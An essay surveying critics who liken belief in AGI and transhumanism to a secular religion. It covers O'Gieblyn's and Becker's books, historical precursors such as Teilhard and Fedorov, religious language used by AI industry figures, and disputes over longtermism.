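# Critics who call the pursuit of AGI a secular religion: Becker, O'Gieblyn and others

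## What it means to call belief in AGI a religion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some people who expect AGI think it will end disease, ageing and death, or end the human species. Since the 1990s, some historians, scholars of religion and journalists have argued that such expectations form a secular religion, meaning a set of beliefs without a god that comes from a religion, resembles one, or serves the same purposes. The best-known statements of this argument are Meghan O'Gieblyn's *God, Human, Animal, Machine* (2021) and Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever* (2025).

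### The terms

People in the field disagree about how capable an AI must be to count as AGI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, used the term for a machine that matches humans and kept "superintelligence" for one that outmatches them, according to Fortune (2023). The journalist Noor Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI's Top Scientist Wanted to "Build a Bunker Before We Release AGI"*, calls AGI an ill-defined industry term and puts it at the point where algorithms outpace human intellect, which is roughly where Sutskever's superintelligence begins. Here superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human, or than all humans together. A person who believes in AGI may therefore be predicting an AI as capable as a very good office worker or something close to an omniscient being, and only the second invites much comparison with God.

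The singularity is a predicted point at which self-improving machine intelligence changes human life in ways no one can foresee. The religion scholar Robert Geraci (2024), in *Religion among Robots*, traces the idea to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who wrote of a "singularity" in 1958, and to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. It could design its own successor, which could then design a better one still. Later writers added Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and extrapolated from it. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who did most to popularise the singularity, defines it in a way that includes a promise to people,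 which Good's argument does not. In a passage quoted by CTNS, the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences, people merge with the superintelligence they have built and their own intelligence grows "millions-fold".

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome biological limits, including death. One method its supporters discuss is mind uploading, which means copying the pattern of a person's brain into a computer, on the theory that the pattern is the person. In *An Interview with Wired's Spiritual Advisor Meghan O'Gieblyn*, O'Gieblyn told the computer scientist Emily Wenger that most transhumanists are not religious and many are atheists. However, there is a Christian Transhumanist Association and a Mormon one.

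Eschatology is a doctrine of how history ends and what becomes of humanity. Christian eschatology includes the return of Christ, the resurrection of the dead and a last judgment. Scholars call an eschatology apocalyptic when believers expect the end to come soon, and as a sudden break rather than a gradual improvement.

### Three claims that one phrase covers

A critic who calls belief in AGI a religion may be making a claim about the belief's history, its use to the people who hold it, or its structure. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence.

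The descent claim is that AGI and transhumanist ideas grew out of Christian ones. Geraci makes this claim when he argues that the hope of a radical break in history, followed by immortal life in new bodies, passed from ancient Jewish apocalyptic writing into Christianity. He argues that this hope stayed strong among American Protestants and persists even in Americans who have left their churches and think of themselves as secular. To establish descent, a historian has to show how the ideas were passed on, by tracing who read what and who grew up among whom.

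The function claim, which is psychological and social, holds that belief in AGI does for its holders what religion does, such as giving them meaning or moral licence. O'Gieblyn's experience supports it. She lost her faith after Bible college, became absorbed in transhumanism, and later said on the radio programme On the Media, in *The Fraught Promise of Salvation Through Technology*, that it had offered her "basically everything that a religious worldview had once offered me". Her testimony is good evidence about one person, but extending it to an industry would take interviews or surveys.

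The resemblance claim is that belief in AGI follows the same pattern as religious belief, whatever its origin. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation within the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings into purified bodies fit to live there. He found all three in popular books on robotics and AI, whose writers are frustrated with bodily life and look forward to a virtual world where uploaded minds live forever. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from Perry World House, a policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, makes the same comparison satirically. In it, a godlike machine arrives in 2027, the faithful upload their minds to its cloud, and those left behind suffer the robot apocalypse. Resemblance is the easiest of the claims to support, since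 a critic only has to find parallels between two texts.

Any of them can be true when the others are false. Medieval monasteries were early centres of clockmaking, but clocks have no religious function today, so a technology can have religious origins without serving as a religion. An idea can also serve a religious function without having religious origins. In 1904 Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", said that it should become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". The religion scholar Suzanne van Geuns, in The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), takes him to mean that eugenics could do the work of religion in matters of statecraft and sex. Eugenics could do this even if Galton's science of heredity had no Christian origins.

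A belief can resemble a religious one without being descended from it, and the sociologist Stef Aupers found an example in Silicon Valley. He spent four months there in 2001 and interviewed about 40 people working on computing, virtual reality and AI, as he recalls in The Immanent Frame's *The future of the religious past* (2026). A software designer in Sunnyvale told him that artificial intelligences "will be our spirits", too complex to understand, and that people would have to strike bargains with them. This resembles animism, the belief that spirits inhabit the natural world, but Aupers does not suppose that it was inherited from animists. He borrows an explanation from the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski, who thought that magic arises where people feel powerless before something they can neither understand nor control. If similar situations produce similar beliefs, the likeness between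 belief in AGI and Christianity may not depend on descent either.

Philosophers had a version of this dispute before anyone applied it to AI. The historian Thomas Moynihan recounts it in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*. Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern idea of progress is only a secular form of Christian eschatology. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that the idea had developed independently, as the expected apocalypse kept failing to arrive and people began to see themselves as the makers of their own history. Progress then took over the role that eschatology had left vacant. On Blumenberg's account, a modern belief can fill a role that religion once filled without being a religious belief itself.

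None of the claims, taken alone, shows whether anyone will build AGI. That depends on what machines can be made to do, not on where a forecast came from. Moynihan finds theological echoes on every side of the AI debate and still holds that the risks are "very real". The comparison with religion can at most weaken the evidence that comes from clever people expecting AGI. If a longing for salvation explained why they expect it, that expectation would count for less, and a listener would have to examine their reasons. Likewise, building AGI would not refute the claims about where the hope for it came from.

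Writers can use the phrase "secular religion" either to dismiss a belief or to investigate it. Van Geuns observes that the philosopher Émile Torres uses it as an accusation of false secularity. She prefers to use it as a sign of where people have begun to attribute miracles to a coming age.

### How the argument developed

The fullest history of the claim that belief in AGI descends from religion is *The Religion of Technology* (1997), which the historian of technology David Noble wrote before the current AI industry existed. Noble argued that for about a thousand years Western inventors and their patrons had pursued the useful arts out of religious expectation. His book runs from medieval monasteries to atomic weapons, space flight, genetic engineering and AI, the subject of a chapter called "The Immortal Mind". The critic George Scialabba, in *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, summarises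 how this expectation arose. Early Christians had thought of practical crafts as a distraction from the spirit or a solace for fallen humanity. During the early Middle Ages some monks and theologians came to see them as a way to recover the perfection that Adam lost, and as a sign that the promised restoration was near. Noble traced that hope through Roger Bacon, Francis Bacon, Boyle and Newton to the engineers of his own day.

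Noble meant the title of his book *The Religion of Technology* "literally and historically". He argued that technology and Christianity had developed together and that religious belief still suffused technological work. In a passage reproduced in the blog The Frailest Thing's 2011 post *The Religion of Technology*, he denied meaning that technology had become "a new (secular) religion" with its own clerical caste and articles of faith. Later writers have not always kept to this distinction. In The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention*, J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen present AI as the latest chapter of Noble's history and, in the same paragraph, ask what the singularity is if not "an apocalyptic fantasy about a messianic robot God". Noble's historical evidence supports their claim about AI's descent, but not the resemblance to religion that their question suggests.

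How well Noble's book supports even that is open to question. In Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles' "The Religion of Technology"*, Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies, objected that the order of events looks wrong. The horse collar, the spread of windmills and new glass-making techniques came before Joachim of Fiore, the twelfth-century prophet whom Barnes takes to be Noble's first major case. Barnes suspects that people wanted better tools anyway and then, in a Christian culture, had to show that their tools were godly. He also objects that Noble quotes religious engineers and religious-sounding biologists but gives the reader no way of knowing how many of their colleagues agreed. Both objections seriously weaken the idea that faith drove invention. They do less to weaken the narrower idea that transhumanists inherited the hope of a perfected, deathless body from Christianity,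 because people can inherit a hope from religious teaching even if that teaching was first used only to justify a tool.

Geraci began studying the subject in the 2000s and named it "Apocalyptic AI". He worked mainly from popular science books, especially those of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, and found the same sequence in them: computing progresses inevitably and exponentially, machines overtake human intelligence, people move their minds into machines, and intelligence spreads through the universe. His 2024 article also suggests why this pattern would reappear among people who have no religion. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge had proposed that people want goods, such as immortality, that no other human can supply, and so imagine gods who can. Geraci infers that people who stop trusting the gods will look for another supplier, and that science was the obvious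 candidate in the twentieth century. He concedes that nobody can prove the theory, and he declines to argue for or against either religious or technological immortality. Because he relies mainly on a few best-selling futurists, his work shows what the apocalyptic version of AI looks like, but much less about how many engineers believe in it.

O'Gieblyn brought the argument to general readers. She is an American essayist who grew up in evangelical Christianity, left it, and has written an advice column for *Wired*. Her essay "Ghost in the Cloud" appeared in *n+1* in 2017, with a shorter version in the *Guardian*. The podcast *Meghan O'Gieblyn's Strange Journey into Transhumanism* (Redding and O'Gieblyn, 2017) is about her discovery that transhumanism, her new faith, was closer to her old one than she had believed. In her 2021 book, she develops that discovery into an account of transhumanism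 as a descendant of Christian hope. Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, writes as an outsider to the belief. In his book, which Farrell (2025) reviewed in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, he attacks the promise of salvation through technology and asks whom it serves. Other critics, including Torres, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the chaplain Greg Epstein and the journalist Will Douglas Heaven, have likened belief in AGI to apocalyptic belief, a cult or a conspiracy theory.

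### Religious language inside the industry

Religious language about AI also comes from people building it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told developers in London in 2024 that working on AI models "definitely feels like being on the side of the angels", and that he prays to be on God's side rather than for God to be on his. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman feels like he's "on the side of the angels"* cites Aymeric Roucher, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, as its source for the remarks. They are weak evidence of religious belief, because "on the side of the angels" is a stock English phrase for being in the right, and the line about God's side is an old one usually credited to Abraham Lincoln. Altman's stated aim of building "magic intelligence in the sky", in a 2023 interview, is odder and harder to explain as idiom.

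Sutskever reportedly led OpenAI staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!" and, at a company retreat, burned an effigy representing "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human interests. Batsheva Labowe-Stoll recounts both in *The Deep Spiritual History of AI*. Three employees who had worked with him told *The Atlantic* in 2023 that he had begun "to behave like a spiritual leader", in a passage that the newsletter writer Jurgen Gravestein quotes. Al-Sibai adds that Sutskever talked to colleagues about building a bunker before AGI's release. She also reports that an OpenAI researcher told the journalist Karen Hao that some people there expected AGI to bring about "a rapture", the evangelical term for the moment when believers are taken up to heaven. These accounts come from colleagues, and burning an effigy at a retreat may have been theatre or team-building. But the chants are better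 evidence for the function claim than any turn of phrase in an interview, because a group took part in them together.

Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, founded an actual church, Way of the Future, in 2015. It became public in 2017, when *Wired* found documents that dedicated it to the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) reported that the church dissolved at the end of 2020. He revived it in 2023, and Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) cited a report that it had a couple of thousand followers. In CathNews' *Former Google engineer's AI church* (2023), he describes systems that can "see everything, be everywhere, know everything" and guide people as God normally would. He also says he wants to help people understand AI and have a say in its use. He is the clearest believer on record,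 but probably also the least typical, since most people who expect AGI have not joined a church.

Nobody has reliably measured how common such belief is. One programmer told Aupers in 2001, "I will become a god!", but Aupers calls the evidence on techno-religion "overly anecdotal". In The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Epstein concedes that many who imagine AI gods may not be serious. Money may also explain the grand language, since people can prophesy to sell something without believing what they say. Geraci told a reporter for Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?* that the fantasy made almost no money twenty years ago, whereas Altman now has "a financial incentive" to say that AGI is near.

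Some insiders use religious words to criticise the belief, and commentators easily mistake them for believers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that he sometimes thinks much of the excitement about AGI comes down to "misplaced religious impulses" in people who grew up without religion. Christianity Today's *AI's Hopes and Dreams are Christianity Repackaged* takes the remark from the journalist Sigal Samuel. Clark was suggesting that AGI serves a religious function for some people around him, while he was helping to run a company that builds advanced AI.

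Labowe-Stoll lists Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, among the figures who are "more explicit" than Altman about their religious aims, and has him stating that AI is "about creating God". The words come from a *New York Times* interview that Fortune (2024) quoted more fully. "The whole AGI rhetoric is about creating God," Mensch said, dismissing his rivals' talk. He added that he was a strong atheist and concluded, "So I don't believe in AGI." The shortened version replaces "AGI rhetoric" with AI and omits his disbelief, so he seems to endorse the view he was rejecting. Mensch's conclusion does not follow, however, because AGI could be technically possible even if the rhetoric about it is religious.

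## O'Gieblyn: transhumanism as a descendant of Christian hope

### From Bible school to Kurzweil

O'Gieblyn has believed in both Christianity and transhumanism. Her evangelical parents homeschooled her and taught her that God made the world in six days, as she told the podcaster Paris Marx in The Nation's *The Religious Foundations of Transhumanism* (2024). At 18 she entered the Moody Bible Institute in Chicago to study theology. Her teachers were dispensationalists, who divide history into ages in which God reveals himself in different ways. They placed the present in the second-to-last age, the "Dispensation of Grace". It would be followed by the Millennial Kingdom, when Christ would return and life would change beyond comprehension. She left after her second year, unable to see how a good and all-powerful God could allow so much suffering. In *God in the Machine* (2017), the *Guardian*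 version of "Ghost in the Cloud", she writes that she mourned the loss of the dispensational story even more than the death of God.

In 2006 O'Gieblyn was working nights as a cocktail waitress when a bartender lent her Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Like the Christian scheme, Kurzweil's divides history into ages and places the present just before everything changes. He says evolution is now in its fifth epoch, when human intelligence begins to merge with technology. Soon afterwards, he predicts, people will move their minds onto computers, stop ageing, remake the earth as a paradise and settle other planets.

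She did not notice this at the time. The pastors of her childhood had kept announcing new dates for the Rapture, but Kurzweil based his dates on Moore's law, and the transhumanists she met on message boards were fierce atheists. She later called her interest in him "a kind of transference", in a passage of her book that The Marginalian's *God, Human, Animal, Machine* reproduces. It had let her keep thinking about the theological problems she had brought from Bible school.

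### The line of descent

O'Gieblyn argues that transhumanism descends from Christianity as well as resembling it, calling it "an outgrowth of Christian eschatology". She supports this by tracing a line of thinkers from the Middle Ages to Silicon Valley, though some of the connections are much stronger than others. Transhumanists usually trace their movement to the Enlightenment instead, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom does in his history of it.

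Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century friar, tried to make an elixir of life that would mimic the effects of the resurrection Paul describes. So a medieval Christian could treat resurrection as a technical project. But O'Gieblyn does not trace any later thinkers in this lineage back to Bacon's elixir.

The word "transhuman" first appeared in English in 1814, in Henry Francis Cary's translation of Dante's *Paradiso*. Dante's flesh changes as he rises into heaven, and he writes, "Words may not tell of that transhuman change." O'Gieblyn learned of the line from Christian transhumanists, who welcomed it. She told Marx that the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who used the word in the twentieth century, probably took it from Dante, but she was guessing ("I imagine"). Even if she is right, Teilhard wrote in French, so he probably didn't find the word in Cary's translation.

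The ideas of Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Orthodox ascetic of the late nineteenth century, are closer to those of modern transhumanists. He took from Darwinism the idea that people could direct their own evolution, and concluded that they should use this power to bring about the resurrection, a task "not of miracle but of knowledge and common labour". O'Gieblyn writes that Teilhard carried this theory into the twentieth century, but she gives no evidence that he had read Fedorov.

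Teilhard, a palaeontologist and priest, proposed in 1949 that a global network of machines would allow human minds to merge until they reached an "Omega Point", at which humanity would break out of time and space and join with God. He did not expect the old humanity to survive, and Moynihan quotes him on the "evacuation, pure and simple, of the old mankind".

O'Gieblyn calls the Omega Point an "obvious precursor" of the singularity and describes it as an intelligence explosion. That phrase makes the two look closer than they are, because Good's intelligence explosion involved no merging of minds. Kurzweil's singularity combines Good's mechanism with a hope much like Teilhard's. Good's argument and Moore's law are enough to explain why Kurzweil forecasts rapid progress, but not why he expects it to end with people transcending their bodies. He may have got that idea from Teilhard. According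 to Cabinet (2017), Teilhard's name began appearing in *Wired* in the 1990s, when his network of minds sounded like a prophecy of the internet. Kurzweil could easily have met the idea before he published his book in 1999, but this doesn't prove that he borrowed it.

The strongest link is between Teilhard and Julian Huxley, the British biologist and eugenicist. They were friends and exchanged ideas, and in a 1951 lecture Huxley proposed a philosophy of "humanity attempting to overcome its limitations", which he called transhumanism. O'Gieblyn argues that he kept Teilhard's vision of evolution and dropped the religious story around it. This supports the claim of descent because Huxley knew the religious source well and his secular version came later.

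O'Gieblyn traces these ideas from Huxley to the extropians, a group of libertarian-minded technology workers who began exchanging newsletters in California in the late 1980s, and then to Kurzweil, who popularized them. Transhumanists have acknowledged both Fedorov and Teilhard as forerunners, though they rarely mention the religion. This is limited evidence of influence, because a movement can choose its forerunners after the fact. O'Gieblyn has good evidence that Huxley, a founder of transhumanism, reworked the ideas of Teilhard, a priest. For most of the other links, she shows that the ideas are similar, and sometimes how one thinker could plausibly have influenced another. Becker later uses much of the same history in his attack on the technology industry.

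### Patterns and souls

Her most detailed comparison concerns what survives death. Kurzweil calls himself a "patternist" and holds that a person is "a pattern of matter and energy that persists over time". He compares it to the ripples in a river, which keep their shape while the water passes through them. On that view, the material carrying the pattern does not matter, so an uploaded person could live as long as somebody maintained the hardware.

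Early Christian theologians faced a similar problem, because they had to explain how God could raise the same person after the body had rotted and its matter had scattered. Tertullian and Origen worried about this at length around the third century. O'Gieblyn told Wenger that such theologians asked whether God would have to restore all the hair and fingernails a person had ever lost. Origen's answer, as she explained it to Marx, was that the soul is a pattern that persists while the body decomposes, and he used the same metaphor as Kurzweil. Gnostic Christians held that only the soul would survive, while their opponents insisted that resurrection had to include the body.

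Transhumanists have split along similar lines. Some want to upload the mind and are content to leave the body behind. Others want to preserve the body, either by freezing it in the hope that it can be revived (cryonics) or by using bionic parts to keep it alive. The philosopher Eric Steinhart defends uploading but denies that it abandons the body, saying it aims at "the intensification of the flesh". O'Gieblyn finds it ironic that transhumanists argue as though nobody had debated these questions before.

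Although striking, the parallel is poor evidence that transhumanism descends from Christianity. O'Gieblyn herself says that transhumanists are obviously not reading the Church Fathers. Her book also includes a much nearer source for patternism in Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He wrote that "we are not stuff that abides, but patterns that perpetuate themselves". O'Gieblyn also told Marx that the division of mind from body is a bias found in children and in cultures worldwide. If so, people would keep reinventing something like the soul whether or not they had inherited Christianity. Anyone who hopes to outlive their body also has to say what survives, and there are few possible answers.

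The comparison can hide the fact that an engineer has to explain how the right person would wake up, which a Christian can leave to God. A computer could run two copies of one pattern, and they could not both be the person who died. Kurzweil keeps his late father's letters, music and diaries in a storage unit and has built a chatbot from his father's writing, with the stated aim of bringing him back. The chatbot may reproduce how his father wrote, but nobody supposes that his father is the one talking. O'Gieblyn lost interest in uploading because many transhumanists admitted they could not promise that an uploaded mind would experience anything, and she saw no use in living forever without experiencing it.

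### The simulation argument as theology

Bostrom's paper "Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?" depends on the same assumption as uploading, that a computer running the right pattern would be conscious. The rest of the argument is arithmetic. Suppose a fraction *f* of civilisations like ours survive long enough to simulate their ancestors in detail, and each of those runs *N* such simulations on average, with as many people in each as in the real history. There are then *fN* simulated histories for every real one, so the share of people who live in simulations is *fN* / (*fN* + 1). If one civilisation in a hundred gets that far and runs 100,000 simulations, *fN* is 1,000 and about 99.9% of people are simulated.

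That result follows unless *f* or *N* is close to zero. Bostrom therefore concludes that either almost no civilisation reaches this stage, or almost none that reaches it wants to run such simulations, or we are almost certainly in a simulation. In her essay, O'Gieblyn describes him as arguing that the last of these is "likely", which is stronger than his conclusion.

The idea of an afterlife caught O'Gieblyn's attention. Bostrom noted that the simulators might "resurrect" dead people in another simulation or promote them to the world outside, and conceded that the simulators would be "like gods" to the people inside. His admirers went further. O'Gieblyn found an argument online that the simulators must be good, because only a stable and harmonious society could build such machines and only virtuous beings could keep a society harmonious. But humans built nuclear weapons without virtue or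 a harmonious society. She began to wonder whether Christ was the programmer's avatar and whether she could pray to someone outside, and she searched her old study Bible for signs of the coming technology.

She no longer believes any of this. In WNYC Studios' *Salvation Through Technology?* she called the simulation hypothesis "a form of creationism" and an argument from design, with programmers in the place of God. She is right about its appeal, since it offers people a maker and perhaps a purpose, but its logic is different. An argument from design starts from a feature of the world that looks planned, such as the eye, and concludes that somebody must have planned it. Bostrom instead reasons from how many simulated people there might be. O'Gieblyn also objects that the simulators would need an origin of their own, and so on without end. That defeats the hypothesis as an explanation of why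 anything exists, but Bostrom's argument was never meant to explain that.

### Metaphors, engineers and inscrutable machines

The book is about more than transhumanism. O'Gieblyn told Publishers Weekly that she wrote it because critics of technology seemed to have "almost a historical amnesia" about older debates on the mind and free will. "All the eternal questions have become engineering problems," she writes. She thinks metaphor is a large part of the reason.

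Descartes compared the mind to a hydraulic system, Leibniz compared it to a mill, people in the early twentieth century compared the brain to a telephone exchange, and people now compare it to a computer. O'Gieblyn told Miklos Mattyasovszky in *Immersed in Another Consciousness* that the computer comparison was useful to scientists because it let them study thought as information processing without having to explain consciousness, which seemed too much like the soul. Then some of them forgot that it was a comparison. She said in The Millions' *Through the Human Lens* (2021) that AI researchers once put words such as "thinking" in quotation marks when describing their systems but gradually stopped, and she points out that in religion, people who refuse to recognise a metaphor are called fundamentalists.

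She concludes that it makes no sense to expect consciousness to emerge from computers, since the metaphor was invented to leave consciousness out. That does not follow, because a model can omit something that the thing it models still has. Whether a computer could be conscious depends on what produces consciousness, which nobody knows. Her history is a good reason not to assume that consciousness will emerge, but it doesn't rule it out.

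Her other main comparison is between opaque algorithms and the God of John Calvin. At Bible school she learned that God had chosen whom to save before they were born. When she objected that this seemed unjust, her professors replied that God's ways were higher than hers. When Job asks God why he is suffering, he gets much the same answer. O'Gieblyn heard it again from defenders of deep learning, the method behind most current AI, in which a system works out its own rules from data. Her essay *Good Shepherds* opens with the 2016 match between the Go champion Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind. AlphaGo made a move so odd that everyone in the room took it for a mistake. Even the program's creator could not explain the move, and AlphaGo won. Courts, hospitals and banks were starting to use such systems. When people complained that nobody could understand them, a common defence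 was that the systems had more data and could detect what humans could not.

In a passage quoted by Chicago Review of Books (2021), O'Gieblyn says that Silicon Valley has resurrected "the God of Calvin and Luther". Art Edwards (2021), reviewing the book in *All the Eternal Questions*, highlights her discussion of Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired*. She takes him to mean that people should stop asking why and "trust the wisdom of algorithms". She objects that they would give up deciding for themselves what counts as justice or a good life.

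This objection is stronger when a machine's answers can be checked independently. A doctor can check a cancer-detecting program against biopsies without knowing how it works, whereas nobody can check Calvin's God that way. But no comparable test shows whether a criminal sentence is just, so deferring to a machine on sentencing because it is cleverer would resemble the deference O'Gieblyn's professors asked of her.

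### What she does not claim, and how her view has changed

O'Gieblyn told WNYC that machines might surpass human intelligence in the near future, so she is not arguing that the technology is impossible. She also does not suggest that everyone should go back to church, and The Point quotes her warning that "reenchantment is never merely return". Its reviewer values her ambivalence because explaining why transhumanism attracts people is harder than calling it outlandish.

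While writing the book, around 2019 and 2020, O'Gieblyn worried that Kurzweil's ideas were out of date. Then she came across longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority now, and thought it was the same ideas under a different name. In the 2024 interview with Marx, she says AI optimists remind her of postmillennialists, who hoped to build a better world through social reform. People who fear that AI will destroy humanity remind her of the premillennialists she grew up among, who expected God to destroy the world and saw no point in trying to stop him. The second comparison is poor in one important respect, because people who work on AI risk are trying to prevent the disaster.

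By then she mainly objected to the idea that AI is inevitable. If no God directs history, she said, then people are choosing to build these machines and could choose otherwise, yet the builders talk as though evolution had decided for them. In *Consciousness, Creativity, and Godlike AI*, published in Nautilus, she describes AGI as an attempt to make a "godlike figure" that would settle political conflicts and moral debates. Her June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, *Donna Haraway's Utopian Promise*, is mostly about corporate power, hidden labour and the way AI may narrow people's political imagination. The religious references that remain are largely a matter of vocabulary, as when she calls companies' efforts to decipher their own models "gnostic". Over the years her focus has shifted from the origins of the belief to what it allows companies to do.

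### Whether a religious origin discredits a belief

Even if O'Gieblyn were right that transhumanism descends from Christian hope, it would not follow that transhumanists are wrong. Newton searched the Bible for hidden meanings, and that doesn't count against his mechanics. Rejecting a belief merely because of its origin is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

Löwith's charge against progress was subtler. As Moynihan explains it, modern thinkers claimed to have broken with tradition and to rely on reason alone. If their central idea was Christian eschatology in disguise, they depended on a tradition they denied using. This kind of charge can embarrass transhumanists who present themselves as pure rationalists, because it shows that they have their own history wrong.

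Blumenberg's reply relies on an idea he called reoccupation. He argued that Christianity taught Europeans to expect answers to very large questions, such as what history is for and how it ends. When people stopped accepting the Christian answers, they kept asking the questions and stretched other ideas to answer them. The idea of progress began as the modest observation that knowledge and inventions accumulate. It became irrational when people used it to give history a goal, and Blumenberg blamed this less on the idea than on the religion that had promised so much. Moynihan's example is Bertrand Russell, a firm atheist who was miserable at the thought that the universe would one day run down. Moynihan suggests that people feel cheated of eternity only if part of them still thinks they were owed it.

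O'Gieblyn's evidence fits Blumenberg's account better than Löwith's. Löwith's account requires the ideas themselves to have passed from one thinker to the next, and she shows little of that beyond the friendship between Teilhard and Huxley. Since Blumenberg's requires only that the questions lasted, Kurzweil could have built his forecast from computer science and then used it to answer what Christians had asked about death and the end of history. O'Gieblyn describes almost exactly this process in her line about eternal questions becoming engineering problems.

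Moynihan, who separates the fear of human extinction from religious apocalypse, applies the same reasoning to AI. He notes that medieval theologians distinguished what God could do with unlimited power from what God had bound himself to do, much as researchers now distinguish unaligned from aligned superintelligence. He takes the risks seriously but distrusts the further hope that an aligned AGI would bring history to a final, perfect state, because that hope looks like an old promise newly attached to AGI. He admits that he stretched his own ideas in this way at the end of his 2020 book on extinction. He also concedes that when an idea was popular long before anyone tested it, part of its appeal today may have nothing to do with the reasons for believing it.

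Kurzweil's first replies to the comparison were combative, but he later responded more favorably to O'Gieblyn. *Like Shattered Glass*, the Anthroposophical Society in America's review of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), reports that he calls religion "deathist rationalization", meaning a way of making peace with death instead of defeating it. In an email quoted in *promise of rapture for high tech elite* (2011), he called any comparison of the singularity to religion "incorrect", because religions arose before science and rest on faith. After reading O'Gieblyn's essay, he wrote to tell her that he liked it and that the difference between atheists and believers in God was "a matter of the choice of metaphor".

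The appeal to science is a fair answer when Kurzweil forecasts computing power, since anyone can compare his predicted dates with actual machines. But no measurement of computing power can show whether a copy of his father's pattern would be his father, as he claims. That claim is also the part of his forecast that people would most like to be true.

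## Becker: salvation through technology and whom it serves

Becker told Benjamin Riley in *More Everything Forever, MORE MORE MORE!* that he was delighted to come across O'Gieblyn's book when he had almost finished his own, because she had the Christian training he lacked. He grew up in a secular Jewish family, and while writing he had been asking Christian friends what some of their words meant to them. In his *Guardian* essay *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy* (2025), he briefly traces the ideas back from the email lists of 1980s and 1990s futurists, through mid-century science fiction, to Christian apocalyptic movements of a century ago. He is more interested in what the belief does for the people who hold it now, some of whom are among the richest in the world.

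### Technology, growth and transcendence

Becker uses the term "ideology of technological salvation" for the belief that technology will solve every problem and lift all limits. He gives it three features, summarised in a sympathetic review, Soft Machines' *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*. The ideology reduces every human problem to a technical one. It is profitable, and so suits an industry that needs endless growth, because if technology is the answer to everything, whoever sells more of it is doing good. It also promises transcendence, meaning escape from the limits of human life, including death.

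Kurzweil makes the promise of transcendence most plainly. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of Becker's book, he expects that by 2029 medicine will add more than a year to life expectancy every year, so people still alive then will be able to live another 500 years. Dying sooner "would be a setback", but he would leave instructions for future robots to scan his frozen corpse and bring back a version of him.

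In Becker's account, people who expect to escape all limits feel free to ignore the limits they face now. In a passage from his book, quoted in Kritik Bakış's *Adam Becker; The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* (2025), he writes that longtermists can ignore conventional morality and people working towards the singularity can ignore death.

### Faith as moral licence

Becker makes a version of the function claim. He told Justin Hendrix in *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense* (2025) that ideas about salvation through technology give tech billionaires a sense of meaning and "moral absolution", so that they don't have to worry about legal or ethical limits. Some of his examples are stronger than others.

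Altman has said that a powerful superintelligence would not find climate change particularly hard to solve. People could ask it how to make clean energy cheaply, how to capture carbon, and how to build a factory to do this for the whole planet. Becker compares this to asking a genie for three wishes. Altman's statement is only a prediction, but in Next Big Idea Club's *Um, No, We're Not Colonizing Mars* Becker adds that Altman is therefore unconcerned about how much power new data centres will need. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, more clearly uses such a prediction to justify harm in the meantime. As Becker reports him, Schmidt thinks that the world will miss its climate goals anyway, so people should use even more energy to reach AGI quickly and let it fix the climate.

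Musk wants a million people living on Mars by 2050, in a colony that could survive a catastrophe on Earth. The user agreement for Starlink, his satellite internet service, calls Mars "a free planet" over which no government on Earth has authority. Becker says this violates international treaties, but the clause harms nobody while Mars is empty. More seriously, he accuses Musk of using the supposed need to reach Mars as an excuse to neglect worker safety at his rocket company, SpaceX. Becker also asks who would benefit from the colony. Its residents would depend on SpaceX even for air, which would give the company more control over them than any employer has on Earth.

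Among longtermist philosophers, the permission comes from arithmetic. Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of "Longtermism" and "Existential Risk"* (2021) gives an example in which 10²³ people could live if humanity spread through the nearby galaxies. Raising the chance of that future by one in ten trillion would add 10 billion lives on average, and so count for more than helping a billion people today. The article also quotes the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who write that in evaluating actions "we can in the first instance often simply ignore" effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years. They were proposing a way to compare good deeds, though, which does not amount to permitting harm.

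Becker disputes longtermism's numbers as well as its morals. He draws on the philosopher David Thorstad, who points out that humanity can expect to last a billion years only if its average risk of extinction is no more than about one in a billion per year. At one in a million per year, the chance of lasting that long is about *e*⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. If people cannot make themselves that safe, the expected future that longtermists use in their calculations is much smaller.

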